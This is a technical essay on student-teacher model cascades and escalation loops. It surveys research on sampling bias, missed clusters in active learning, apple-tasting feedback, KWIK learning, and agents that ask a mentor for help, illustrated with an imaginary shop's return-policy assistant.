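Training a student on the inputs it escalates can make it worse at easy ones. Suppose a shop uses a student model to handle return requests and accepts 95 per cent of them. The student handles most requests confidently and escalates the odd cases, 60 per cent of which the shop refuses. If the student trains only on the escalated requests, its training data contains more refusals than acceptances. With enough capacity and data, it could learn that refusals are this common only among odd cases. A small student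 might instead become more likely to refuse any request.

A model can also *forget* an old skill while training on something else. If the operators keep updating the same student with only the newest labels, it gets no practice on questions about opening hours. Both Ramírez and colleagues and Baykal and colleagues avoid this by retraining afresh each time on all the labels so far. But that doesn't help if the pool of labels contains few easy questions.

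The harm isn't always large. Ramírez and colleagues found that students trained on uncertain queries did about as well on average as those trained on an ordinary sample.

One remedy is to mix in ordinary inputs. In Baykal and colleagues' method, every student trains on a starting set of correctly labelled ordinary images along with the images the teacher labels. Christiano and colleagues start with problems of size 8 and increase the size whenever the student reaches 85 per cent accuracy on its training data. Half the problems are at the current size, and the rest come from a range that includes the smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues don't measure how much this mixture helps. The shop could pay once to label a few thousand ordinary questions and include them in every round. Using the student's own unescalated answers would be free, but would train the next student on any confident errors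 among them.

### Leaving out what neither model gets right

Another remedy is to stop training the student on things it probably can't learn. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, do this one token at a time. Their loss for a training answer y is

−Σ_i α_i [ w log p_S(y_i) + (1 − w) Σ_v p_L(v) log p_S(v) ]

where p_S and p_L are the probabilities that the small and large models give to the next token, v runs over all possible tokens, and w sets the balance between the correct answer and the large model's probabilities. The switch α_i is 1 if either model's most probable token is the correct one, y_i, and 0 if both are wrong. The student therefore ignores tokens that neither model can predict, but still trains on the rest of the same answer.

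They tested this with two of Google's PaLM 2 models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the new loss raised the cascade's accuracy by about two percentage points for the same amount of computation. The paper reports that it saved 13 per cent of the computation at a fixed accuracy of 87 per cent, and 50 per cent at 86 per cent accuracy. On translation, the small model itself improved, but the cascade benefited less than it did on classification tasks.

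Two variants of the switch help explain the result. One kept only the tokens that the large model predicted correctly, and it worked nearly as well as the full method. The other kept only the tokens that the small model already predicted correctly, and the small model learned very slowly because it rarely trained on its own mistakes.

The student improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Wang and colleagues expected this, because the method removes more of the training signal from difficult tasks. The losses are acceptable in a cascade if the student escalates the tasks it got worse at. But the usual loss function trains a model to spread its probability over many tokens when it can't predict the next one. Without that training, the student may remain confident on inputs it should escalate.

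The method is also hard to use in an escalation loop, because α_i depends on the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had benchmark answers, but the shop has only the teacher's. If the teacher writes its most probable token at each step and the shop treats the result as correct, the teacher always counts as correct, so α_i is always 1 and the method reduces to ordinary distillation. To avoid this, the shop would need answers that don't come from the teacher for at least some of its questions.

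### Correcting the answer and correcting the rule

The teacher's label can improve the student's answer and show whether the student needed to escalate. Even when the student can't learn the answer, the label remains useful because it supports escalating similar questions in future.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) has a theorem that helps to separate these effects. Let D be 1 when the student escalates and 0 otherwise, let p be the share of inputs it escalates, and let e_S and e_T be the error rates that the student and teacher would have on all inputs. The error rate of the whole system is then

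(1 − p)e_S + p·e_T + Cov(D, teacher wrong) − Cov(D, student wrong)

The first two terms give the error rate if the system escalated the same share of inputs at random. The covariances measure how closely escalation tracks each model's mistakes. Suppose the student would get 120 of 1,000 questions wrong and the teacher 30. Escalating 200 questions at random would leave 102 errors on average. If the 200 escalated questions include 80 of the student's errors and 20 of the teacher's, the total falls to 60. Improving the student's answers reduces e_S, while improving the escalation rule raises the covariance with the student's mistakes.

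A model can be good at judging whether its answers are right but mediocre at answering. The same paper found that Llama 3.1 405B worked especially well as the first model in a cascade because it was better at this judgment, although its own accuracy was unimpressive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, cascade-aware training improved the small model's accuracy over all questions on one reading task. On another, it barely changed overall accuracy, but the answers the model was confident in became more accurate.

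When the escalation rule is a confidence threshold, training the student changes both its answers and which questions it escalates. Training on a question that the student can't really learn may make it memorise the teacher's answer, which can raise its confidence on similar questions without making it more accurate. Nie and colleagues' cascade and Zhang and Cho's safety classifier avoid this by using a separate escalation rule. The operators can then leave the question out of the student's training data and use the label only to train the rule, as an example of a question the student got wrong.

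To do this, the operators need to store the student's original answer and confidence along with the teacher's label. That record shows how the student did on a question before training on it. After retraining, the student may get the question right because it has memorised the answer.

Shared mistakes also distort this use of the labels. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges others, it overrates the less accurate ones because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. A teacher that marks the student's answers to escalated inputs would probably overrate the student too, so the operators might conclude that the student can safely escalate less.

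Labels from escalated questions are better evidence that the rule escalates too much than that it escalates too little. If the student was right on nearly all the questions just below the threshold, the operators have some reason to lower it. If it was wrong on 30 per cent of them, it is probably wrong on many just above the threshold too, and they should raise it. But if the threshold is 0.9 and the false gift-card answers score 0.99, the student's error rate on questions that scored 0.88 gives little information about those answers.

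## Why errors the student never flags can survive every round

If the student gives a false answer a confidence score of 0.99, the shop won't be willing to set a threshold high enough to escalate the question. Improving or adding labels for the escalated questions won't directly correct the error. A comparison of two imaginary shops shows why.

### Two teachers, one dataset

The shops have the same customers, the same starting student and the same returns policy, except that the strict shop refuses to exchange gift cards for cash and the generous shop allows it. Each teacher applies its own shop's policy without error, so the two teachers disagree only on questions about returning gift cards. In both shops the student tells customers that they can have the cash, and it is too confident to escalate the question.

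In round 1 the student escalates the same questions in both shops, none of them about gift cards, and the two teachers give the same answers, so the aggregated datasets are identical. If both shops train with the same random numbers, retraining produces identical students. These students escalate the same questions in round 2, and the same happens in each later round as long as neither flags a gift-card question. After 100 such rounds the two students are still identical, and their gift-card answers are right in the generous shop but wrong in the strict one.

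The argument works for any size of model and any training method, because it assumes only that the student depends on its starting point and its labels. It also gives a lower bound on the error. Let R be a set of inputs that the student never flags and on which the two teachers always differ, and let P(R) be the share of all inputs that fall in R. Whatever the student answers to an input in R, it contradicts at least one of the teachers, so

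error in the strict shop + error in the generous shop ≥ P(R)

and at least one of the shops has an error rate of P(R)/2 or more. If gift-card questions make up 0.5 per cent of the total, the strict shop bears the whole 0.5 per cent here, however many labels it collects.

The student may still be right about inputs it never flags, but if so, the reason lies in its earlier training or in what it has generalised from labels on other inputs. Suppose that corrected answers about vouchers lead the student to refuse cash for gift cards too. Both shops have the same voucher labels, so the student changes in the same way in both. This corrects its answers about gift cards in the strict shop and makes them wrong in the generous one. It may be reasonable to expect gift cards to work like vouchers, but the loop never checks whether they do.

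A customer's complaint would distinguish the two shops because it brings in information from outside the loop. They would also differ if retraining lowered the student's confidence about gift cards. The student would then escalate a gift-card question, the teachers would give different answers, and the datasets would differ from then on.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The same failure occurs in active learning. Its most common method, *uncertainty sampling*, resembles the escalation loop because it picks the inputs that the current model is least sure about from an unlabelled pool. As training goes on, the labelled inputs look less and less like the inputs in the pool, a difference known as *sampling bias*. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, call this bias the most fundamental challenge in the field and show that it can do permanent harm.

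In their example, the inputs are points on a line, each with a correct label of + or −. The student has a single threshold, w, and answers − to everything left of w and + to everything right of it. The inputs lie in four groups, and the table compares the threshold the student learns with the best one available.

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | Correct label | Learned threshold (middle of the centre group) | Best threshold (between far left and near left) |
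|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | − | right | right |
| Near left | 5% | + | **wrong** | right |
| Centre, left half | 2.5% | − | right | **wrong** |
| Centre, right half | 2.5% | + | right | right |
| Far right | 45% | + | right | right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The student begins with a few labels on randomly chosen inputs. Most inputs are in the two large groups, so a small sample may well come entirely from those. The student then puts its threshold somewhere in the centre group and queries the label of the input nearest the threshold. That input is also in the centre group, and so is every input it queries later. The labels locate the point in the centre group where − changes to +, and the threshold settles there.

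Every label in this process is correct, and the student ends up with no errors in the centre group. However, it misclassifies the entire near-left group and never escalates those inputs, because they are far enough from its threshold that its confidence is high. Its error rate stays at 5 per cent even with unlimited labels, although a different threshold would give 2.5 per cent. A first sample of ten inputs contains none from the near-left group about 60 per cent of the time, and a first sample of 100 contains none about 0.6 per cent of the time.

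The example depends on no threshold getting all four groups right. If one did, querying near the boundary would find it, much as a binary search would. The student in this example is too simple for its task, but a more flexible student can also have blind spots, as Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) show in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*.

In one example, the inputs lie along a line in three groups, A, B and C, in that order. A and C share one label and B has the other. If the first labels come only from A and B, the student draws a boundary between them and keeps asking about inputs close to it. It confidently gives C the same label as B. A student that can draw several boundaries could classify all three groups correctly, and might do so after a single label from C, but it never asks for one.

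Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to group similar inputs into clusters before asking for any labels. Their algorithm then queries random inputs from each cluster, splits clusters whose labels are mixed, and queries elsewhere once a cluster seems to have almost entirely one label. The near-left group would get some labels under this scheme no matter how confident the student was about it. Dasgupta's lecture slides, *Recent advances in active learning*, list two other ways to manage sampling bias: labelling everything, and giving more weight to labels that the learner was unlikely to collect.

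### Missed clusters in news archives

Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) reported this problem in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*. They trained classifiers to recognise news stories on a given subject. Stories on one subject often fall into several distinct clusters, and uncertainty sampling can concentrate on the boundary of one cluster while the classifier confidently rejects the others. They named this the *missed cluster effect*. In a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were still in missed clusters after 100 rounds of queries.

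A year later, the same three researchers published more detailed figures in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). They trained classifiers for 43 categories of Reuters stories, starting each time from five relevant and five irrelevant documents. In the category for war and civil war, a classifier trained on all the available labels found 77 per cent of the relevant stories, but after 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling, the classifier found only 54 per cent.

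These classifiers made few mistakes that a reader would notice. When the war classifier accepted a story, it was right 83 per cent of the time. The classifier for one industry category was right about 84 per cent of the stories it accepted but found only 11 per cent of those it should have accepted, so someone who read only the accepted stories would have thought it was working well.

Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to direct queries to the missed clusters. From round 50, their method picked ten terms typical of the documents labelled so far and limited further queries to documents containing at least one of them. In the war category, relevant stories were about 15 times as common among these documents as in the rest of the pool, and the classifier was wrongly rejecting most of those stories. The share of war stories found rose to about 69 per cent, but accuracy on accepted stories fell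 to about 76 per cent.

Over all 43 categories, recall rose by an average of only 5.1 per cent of its previous value, and the rarest categories gained nothing. The method finds stories that share some vocabulary with the labelled ones, so it would miss a blind spot that has no such link to what the learner has already seen.

Schütze and colleagues also concluded that, because uncertainty sampling distorts the training set, it is hard to tell from that set whether the classifier has learned a category at all. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the distortion and identify the categories the classifier has learned, but they also described situations where active learning still succeeds.

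Modern language models start with far more knowledge than these classifiers did. *DEUCE* (2025), a study of active learning with pretrained language models, suggests that this knowledge could be used to spread queries over more kinds of input. But it notes that most existing remedies for missed clusters need some initial labelled examples, and it describes the problem as still open for learners that start with none.

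### A blind spot that ended by accident

Tomanek and colleagues tracked one blind spot from round to round. Their students learned to find two kinds of names in text, one common and one rare. In one experiment, the common names were types of cancer and the rare ones were people's names. The texts combined medical abstracts with news reports, so the two kinds never appeared in the same sentence. Words in cancer names outnumbered words in people's names by more than nine to one.

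The student began with 20 labelled sentences that contained no names of diseases or people. In each later round, it received labels for the 200 words it was least sure about. It soon learned to recognise the names of diseases but missed the names of people for more than 4,000 words, or about 20 rounds. Because this was a simulation, Tomanek and colleagues had the correct labels and could see that the student was highly confident about the words it was getting wrong. If they had stopped at that point, the student would have had good results on diseases and none on people.

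The blind spot then disappeared quickly. The student occasionally tagged part of a person's name as a possible disease, with low confidence, and so escalated the input. The label identified the text as a person's name. A few such labels lowered the student's confidence on other people's names, so it escalated more of them, and its accuracy rose steeply. The labels corrected the student even though it had first flagged these inputs for the wrong reason.

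This is the best evidence here that a blind spot can end without outside help. Tomanek and colleagues expect such an accident to be more likely if the missed inputs are common or resemble something the student is unsure about. It may be more likely for gift-card questions because they resemble questions about vouchers, but it is unlikely for a rare question that resembles nothing else.

However, the student in this experiment had to choose 200 words in every round, even when it was confident. Once it had settled most of the difficult disease names, it had to choose from words it was surer about. With a fixed escalation threshold of 0.9, by contrast, nothing goes to the teacher if every score is above 0.9. A rule that always escalates the least confident 10 per cent of inputs is closer to the experiment and is more likely to send the teacher a confident error by accident.

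How much text the student sends at a time also matters. Tomanek and colleagues ran the experiment with whole sentences instead of single words. This didn't help when no sentence contained both kinds of name, and the student overlooked people's names for almost 30,000 words. On a set of biomedical abstracts, selecting sentences largely avoided the blind spot, which remained when the student selected words. In those abstracts, 26 per cent of the sentences that mentioned the common kind of name also mentioned the rare kind, so a sentence sent for a name of the common kind often came back with labels for the rare kind too.

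The shop could easily use this effect. If a customer asks about a voucher and a gift card in the same message, and the student is unsure only about the voucher, the system could send the teacher the whole message instead of just the doubtful part. The teacher would then label both parts. This wouldn't catch errors in messages that ask only about gift cards, but the student could learn from the messages that ask about both.

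### How far corrections spread

Labelling uncertain inputs often improves a model's answers to many unlabelled inputs. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling and reported that it reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. In 6 of their 10 categories, a classifier trained on 999 examples chosen mostly by uncertainty scored higher on average than one trained on the full set of 319,463.

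*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) reports a similar pattern in a small neural text classifier. On a question-classification task, uncertainty sampling matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset while using 12 per cent of it. But a student that gets every input in a group wrong loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy if the group makes up 0.5 per cent of inputs.

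The closest recent evidence for language models in a cascade comes from Wu and colleagues' Inter-Cascade, which gives the student the teacher's advice instead of retraining it. The student could use that advice on queries it would never have flagged, but on most of the benchmarks where every query received an answer, silent errors didn't fall.

Those totals could hide corrections, because the advice may have fixed old silent errors while new ones took their place among the queries the student no longer escalated. Separating the two effects would require following the same queries with and without the advice.

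### Why the first labels matter

A classifier can do better with 999 labels than with 319,463. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) explains this odd result, and the same explanation accounts for blind spots.

Operators usually want a classifier with a low error rate, but the error rate is very hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a substitute such as the logistic loss. The logistic loss also depends on inputs far from the decision boundary, so a large group of distant inputs can pull the boundary to a place where the classifier makes more errors than necessary.

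A small shift in the boundary changes only the answers to inputs that lie right beside it. The slope of Z therefore depends on those inputs alone, and they are the ones that uncertainty sampling selects. Mussmann and Liang prove that as the number of inputs to choose from grows, the average gradient of the training loss on the selected input approaches

(−ψ′(0) / b(θ)) ∇Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, b(θ) is the density of inputs at its boundary, and −ψ′(0) is a positive constant that equals ½ for the logistic loss. Training on an input at the boundary moves the classifier, on average, in a direction that reduces its error rate (the proof requires enough regularisation to keep each update small). Uncertainty sampling can beat training on all the data because it indirectly minimises the error rate, which is what operators care about.

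But Z can have several low points, and a method that only moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches. Dasgupta and Hsu's student is stuck at such a point. To reach the better threshold, it would have to move left across half of the centre group, raising its error rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and then across the near-left group, lowering it to 2.5 per cent. If the first sample had included one input from the near-left group and none from the centre, the student would have settled at the better threshold from the start.

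Mussmann and Liang show the same thing in two dimensions. They used four clusters holding 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the inputs, arranged so that a straight boundary could separate the classes only by misclassifying one cluster. Training on random inputs gave an error rate of 18 per cent. Uncertainty sampling started with two labelled inputs, one from each class, and ended with an error rate of just over 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on which two it started with. In the worst runs, the student ended up confidently wrong about the largest cluster.

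They then used 25 real datasets, with starting samples of 2 to 7,000 labels and ten runs for each size. Each run continued until the learner had gone 1,000 steps without choosing a new input, much like an escalation loop that has stopped producing new kinds of question. Some runs ended with fewer errors than training on the full dataset. On most datasets, though, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most starting sample sizes. Larger starting samples made the results better and more consistent. Kottke, Herde and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach*, attribute poor results like these to the fact that the method doesn't search for large regions of wrong answers.

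If the shop buys labels for a random sample of 600 questions before the loop begins, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one question from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the total. One label may be enough to lower the student's confidence on that group and start the kind of recovery that Tomanek and colleagues saw. But if the student needs 200 labels from the group to learn the right answer, a random sample would have to contain about 40,000 questions.

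Uncertainty sampling can go wrong even when no cluster is missed. In *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) analyse a student that places its boundary halfway between the average inputs of two classes and always requests a label for an input exactly on that boundary. Each label pulls one of the averages towards the boundary, so the two averages converge on a single point. If a run of unlucky labels moves one average past the correct boundary, the student's boundary can never return to the correct position.

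This can happen only where the classes overlap, meaning the same input may receive either label. A teacher that answers borderline questions inconsistently would create this overlap in an escalation loop. The result applies most strictly to a student that can generate a new input exactly at its boundary every time. With a fixed pool, some selected inputs lie outside the gap and can widen it again.

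### Five hundred questions about gift cards

Whether the student corrects a blind spot depends heavily on the share of those inputs it comes to flag. In a made-up example, a shop receives 100,000 questions in each round, and 0.5 per cent of them, or 500, are about returning gift cards. The student gets all of these wrong and needs 200 correct labels on them to learn the right answer.

At first the student flags none of the gift card questions. Suppose that new labels on vouchers then lower its confidence on gift cards, so it starts to flag 10 per cent of these questions. The loop gains 50 labels a round and reaches 200 in the fourth round. Over those rounds, 1,800 customers still receive a wrong answer that nobody has checked. If the student continues to flag none, the loop gains no labels on gift cards, however many rounds it runs.

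The share needn't stay at 10 per cent, because the student changes after each round. The table gives some of the possibilities.

| Flagged share of the group after the first 10 per cent | New labels in the first four rounds | Round in which the total reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each round | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 3 |
| Stays the same | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 4 |
| Falls by a tenth each round | 50, 45, 41, 36 | 5 |
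| Falls by a fifth each round | 50, 40, 32, 26 | 8 |
| Halves each round | 50, 25, 13, 6 | never |

When the share halves each round, the total approaches 100. If each round's share is r times the previous one, the total approaches 50/(1 − r), which exceeds 200 only if r is above 0.75. A blind spot can therefore survive even though the student flagged part of it at the start, and the gift card labels in the dataset might persuade the operators that the problem is under control.

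The doubling case resembles the recovery in the experiment of Tomanek and colleagues, where each label made the student less sure about similar inputs. For the halving case, consider a student whose confidence in its answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where d is the distance of the input from the student's boundary and k determines how steeply confidence rises. With an escalation threshold of 0.9, the student flags inputs for which d is less than ln 9/k, or about 2.2/k. If k is 1, it flags everything within 2.2 units of the boundary. Retraining on labels that mostly confirm its answers may raise k to 2, and the student then flags only inputs within 1.1 units. Gift-card questions at a distance of 1.5 would drop out of the teacher's reach without any change in the student's answers to them.

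Two hundred gift-card labels may also be too few. If the shop escalates 20,000 questions in each round, these labels make up 0.25 per cent of the dataset after four rounds. A small student may then give up accuracy on gift-card questions to get more common ones right. But what it learns about vouchers may reduce the number of gift-card labels it needs, perhaps to none.

An operator can't tell from the loop's own records what share of the student's mistakes it flags. The records contain the 50 gift-card questions that went to the teacher, but nothing marks the other 450 as mistakes. Sending the teacher a small random share of unflagged questions would ensure that it still provides some labels, however confident the student is.

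### Tasting apples and lending money

Other fields have studied learners that see the results of only some of their decisions. *Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) models a learner that accepts or rejects each item in a series and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it. Someone who learns to pick apples by tasting them notices when they bite into a bad one, but never finds out that an apple they threw away was sweet. If they wrongly believe that all green apples are sour, they stop tasting green apples, so nothing corrects the belief.

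Harris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Strategic Apple Tasting* that lending and hiring have the same structure. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. If its model wrongly rejects all applicants from some trade, its records will never include one of them who repaid. Bail poses a similar problem, since a judge sees whether a defendant returns for trial only after releasing them. Researchers call such data *selective labels* because an earlier decision determined which cases have a recorded outcome.

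A bank that confidently lends to a bad borrower loses money and learns from the mistake, so only its wrong refusals stay hidden. The escalation loop gives the shop's student no feedback on any confident answer, so both a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" can last indefinitely. Complaints to the shop may reveal some of these errors, whereas a rejected loan applicant can seldom prove that they would have repaid.

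*Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how much one-sided, or apple-tasting, feedback can increase a learner's mistakes. It considers realizable tasks, in which some rule in the learner's class is always right. When the learner sees the correct answer after every decision, the expected number of mistakes over T decisions either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √T.

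A rough calculation shows where a √T can come from. Suppose the learner sees T apples of a kind it believes is always bad, but tastes each one anyway with probability p. If the belief is correct, it makes about pT mistakes by biting into bad apples. If the belief is wrong and one taste is enough to correct it, the learner makes about 1/p mistakes by throwing away good apples before that taste. Setting p to 1/√T makes both numbers equal to √T. For 10,000 apples, that means a 1 per cent chance of tasting each one and about 100 mistakes either way. A learner that never tastes this kind of apple makes no mistakes if its belief is correct, but throws away all 10,000 good apples if it is wrong.

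Until recently, nearly all known methods for apple tasting relied on chance in this way. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) proves that, for realizable tasks, any class learnable with random choices is also learnable without them, with a number of mistakes that grows at most a little faster than √T.

The model in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) matches the escalation loop even more closely. Their learner may decline to classify an input, and it receives the correct answer only when it declines. They suggest that declining could represent calling on more resources, such as a stronger model. They also allow tasks that aren't realizable, so declining some inputs may remain the best choice however long the learner trains.

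## Conditions under which an unflagged input is sure to be right

The student in the two shops failed because it chose one gift-card policy when its labels fitted two. Suppose it had instead kept every policy that fitted its labels and escalated any question on which two of them disagreed. It would have kept both the strict and the generous policy, so it would have escalated the first question about returning a gift card to the teacher, whose answer would have ruled out one of them. Under two assumptions, a student like this is right about everything it doesn't escalate.

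### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, call this method *selective sampling*. The student chooses from a fixed class of *hypotheses*, which are rules that give an answer to every possible input. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the labels so far. The *region of uncertainty* is the set of inputs that at least two hypotheses in the version space answer differently. The student asks for labels only in that region, so each label removes at least one hypothesis from the version space.

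The guarantee requires that every label is correct and that the task is realizable, meaning that some hypothesis h\* in the class is right about every input. The proof has three steps.

1. Every label agrees with h\*, so h\* always stays in the version space.
2. If the student doesn't flag an input x, all the hypotheses in the version space give x the same answer.
3. One of those hypotheses is h\*, so the shared answer is h\*(x), which is right.

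Nothing in the proof depends on how the labelled inputs were chosen, so sampling bias does no harm here.

The number of escalations depends on the student's hypothesis class. If the student learns a threshold on a line, the thresholds consistent with the labels so far lie between the rightmost − label and the leftmost + label, and the student flags only inputs in that gap. With inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and the correct threshold at 0.5, it would escalate about 23 of the first 100,000 inputs on average and get all the others right.

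Other classes require many more labels. The lecture slides *Active Learning* describe inputs on a circle that the student divides with a straight line. The line may cut off only a short arc, and if each possible arc holds 0.5 per cent of the inputs, the student may need about 200 labels to find the right one. Intervals on a line can require even more. If the correct answer is + inside one interval and − elsewhere, a tiny interval could still lie between any two inputs labelled −. To avoid silent errors, the student has to flag every new input until it receives its first + label.

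### A limit on "I don't know"

A useful guarantee therefore has to limit escalations as well as errors. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define KWIK learning, which does both. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know" and receive a label. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The guarantee still applies, then, when the student's actions influence its later inputs, as in the multi-step tasks that DAgger was designed for.

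For a finite class of |H| hypotheses and labels without errors, the version-space method meets this standard with at most

|H| − 1

admissions. The student makes an admission only when two hypotheses disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them, and h\* always survives. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one troublemaker, who starts a fight whenever he is there, and one peacemaker, who prevents it. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups of customers but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that has to predict fights needs to admit ignorance at most 89 times.

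"Knows What It Knows" gives an example of how a learner that guesses can get stuck. An agent travels repeatedly through a small network of roads, where the cost of each stretch depends on unknown weights. On its first trip it takes a route that costs 13. It then fits plausible weights to the costs it observed, estimates that both other routes cost 14, and takes the first route forever, although one of the others costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data don't determine the cost of one stretch of the 12-cost route, and would try that route.

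Noisy labels raise the price. If a teacher approves a certain borderline request only some of the time, the learner can estimate how often with

(1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

labels. To get within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 738 labels for that one request.

Some classes of rules require many escalations even without noise. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when certain of n conditions all hold, and the student has to learn which ones. A student that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK student, which must never answer wrongly, may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes against roughly a million escalations. Guessing doesn't work here because the student has to be told about each mistake, and retraining only on escalated inputs doesn't reveal mistakes on unflagged ones. *Trading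 off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses learners that may make a limited number of mistakes in return for fewer "I don't know" answers.

Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, connects KWIK learning with predicting a human's answers only where the predictions are reliable, and collecting training data elsewhere. This guarantee of reliability also depends on realizability, meaning that the truth lies within the class of hypotheses the learner considers. Li and colleagues require the limit on how often the learner says "I don't know" to hold even if the truth lies outside that class, but they don't require its answers to be accurate in that case. A student that can't represent the right answers would therefore still stop escalating inputs, even though its own answers could be wrong.

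### Imitators that doubt their own models

When a teacher is inconsistent, one contrary label isn't enough to rule out a hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, weight hypotheses instead of eliminating them. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the teacher and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's actions well. It considers only models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives.

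Suppose two leading models put the probability that the teacher would approve a refund at 0.6 and 0.9, and so the probability of refusal at 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks the teacher with the remaining probability of 0.3.

The main assumption is that the list includes the true model of the teacher, with some starting weight w. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model then stays among the leading ones forever. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than the teacher to take any given action, so it only takes actions the teacher might take. Events that would be extremely unlikely if the teacher were acting also remain unlikely, provided that the environment responds the same way to both. Unlike DAgger's theorem, this result doesn't require repeated attempts at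 the same task.

The probability q_t of asking for help at step t satisfies

E[Σ_t q_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests must therefore become rare, though they may never stop. But with two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any service will run.

The imitator asked for help far less in a simulation, where it chose restaurants for three demanding clients and its list held about half a million models. Over 20 runs, it made an average of 487 requests in 32,768 steps, or about 4 per cent of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. However, the true model was on the list. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as a main weakness, along with the need to choose α well, and write that some mismatch between a real teacher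 and any computer model is inevitable.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) also applies selective sampling to imitation, using regression models that the learner updates as labels arrive.

### When a mistake can't be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers tasks where one mistake can do irreparable harm. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over T steps. Whenever the agent asks, a *mentor* with a fixed policy shows what it would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

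Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to 0 as T grows, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action. There are more sections than the agent will ask about but far fewer than T, so it keeps returning to sections where it can only guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

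The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn online. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any one place. The second is *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action for a similar input x′ on input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant.

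1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor, whatever the input, and gives more weight to policies that predicted the mentor's action.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the action that the policy recommends.
3. If the mentor has taken that action on a sufficiently similar input before, the agent takes it. If not, it asks.

Random requests keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test keeps each one cheap. An unflagged input may therefore still get the wrong action, but total regret falls to 0 as T grows. So does the share of steps on which the agent asks, which is roughly

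T^(−1/(4n+2))

for inputs described by n numbers, leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this comes to 10 per cent for n = 1 and 72 per cent for n = 10. For n = 768, a common length for the lists of numbers that represent texts, it is 99.6 per cent.

Gift cards also show how local generalization can fail. Suppose the strict shop pays cash for vouchers but not for gift cards. Questions about the two may look almost identical, so the similarity test would let the student promise cash for a gift card. Every such answer would be wrong, even though the assumption implies that this does hardly any harm.

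Plaut and colleagues prove that, without local generalization, an agent can't both stop asking the mentor and stay safe, even when the mentor simply takes one action inside an interval and another outside it. The agent asks about too few points to find a short interval, and a single mistake inside it is fatal. The version-space student flagged everything when learning intervals because of the same difficulty.

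The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents whose actions determine which states they reach. The agent gets one attempt, may never be able to return from a bad state, and has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. An untried action could lead to lasting high reward or lasting low reward, and without help the agent can't tell which. The paper compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so any reward lost because of an earlier mistake counts against the agent.

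Under local generalization and standard online-learning assumptions, the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both fall to 0, even with infinitely many states. Progress is again slow in high dimensions, because the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions. With n = 10, the bound on the average shortfall is still about half its initial value after a million steps, ignoring constants.

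### When no threshold fits

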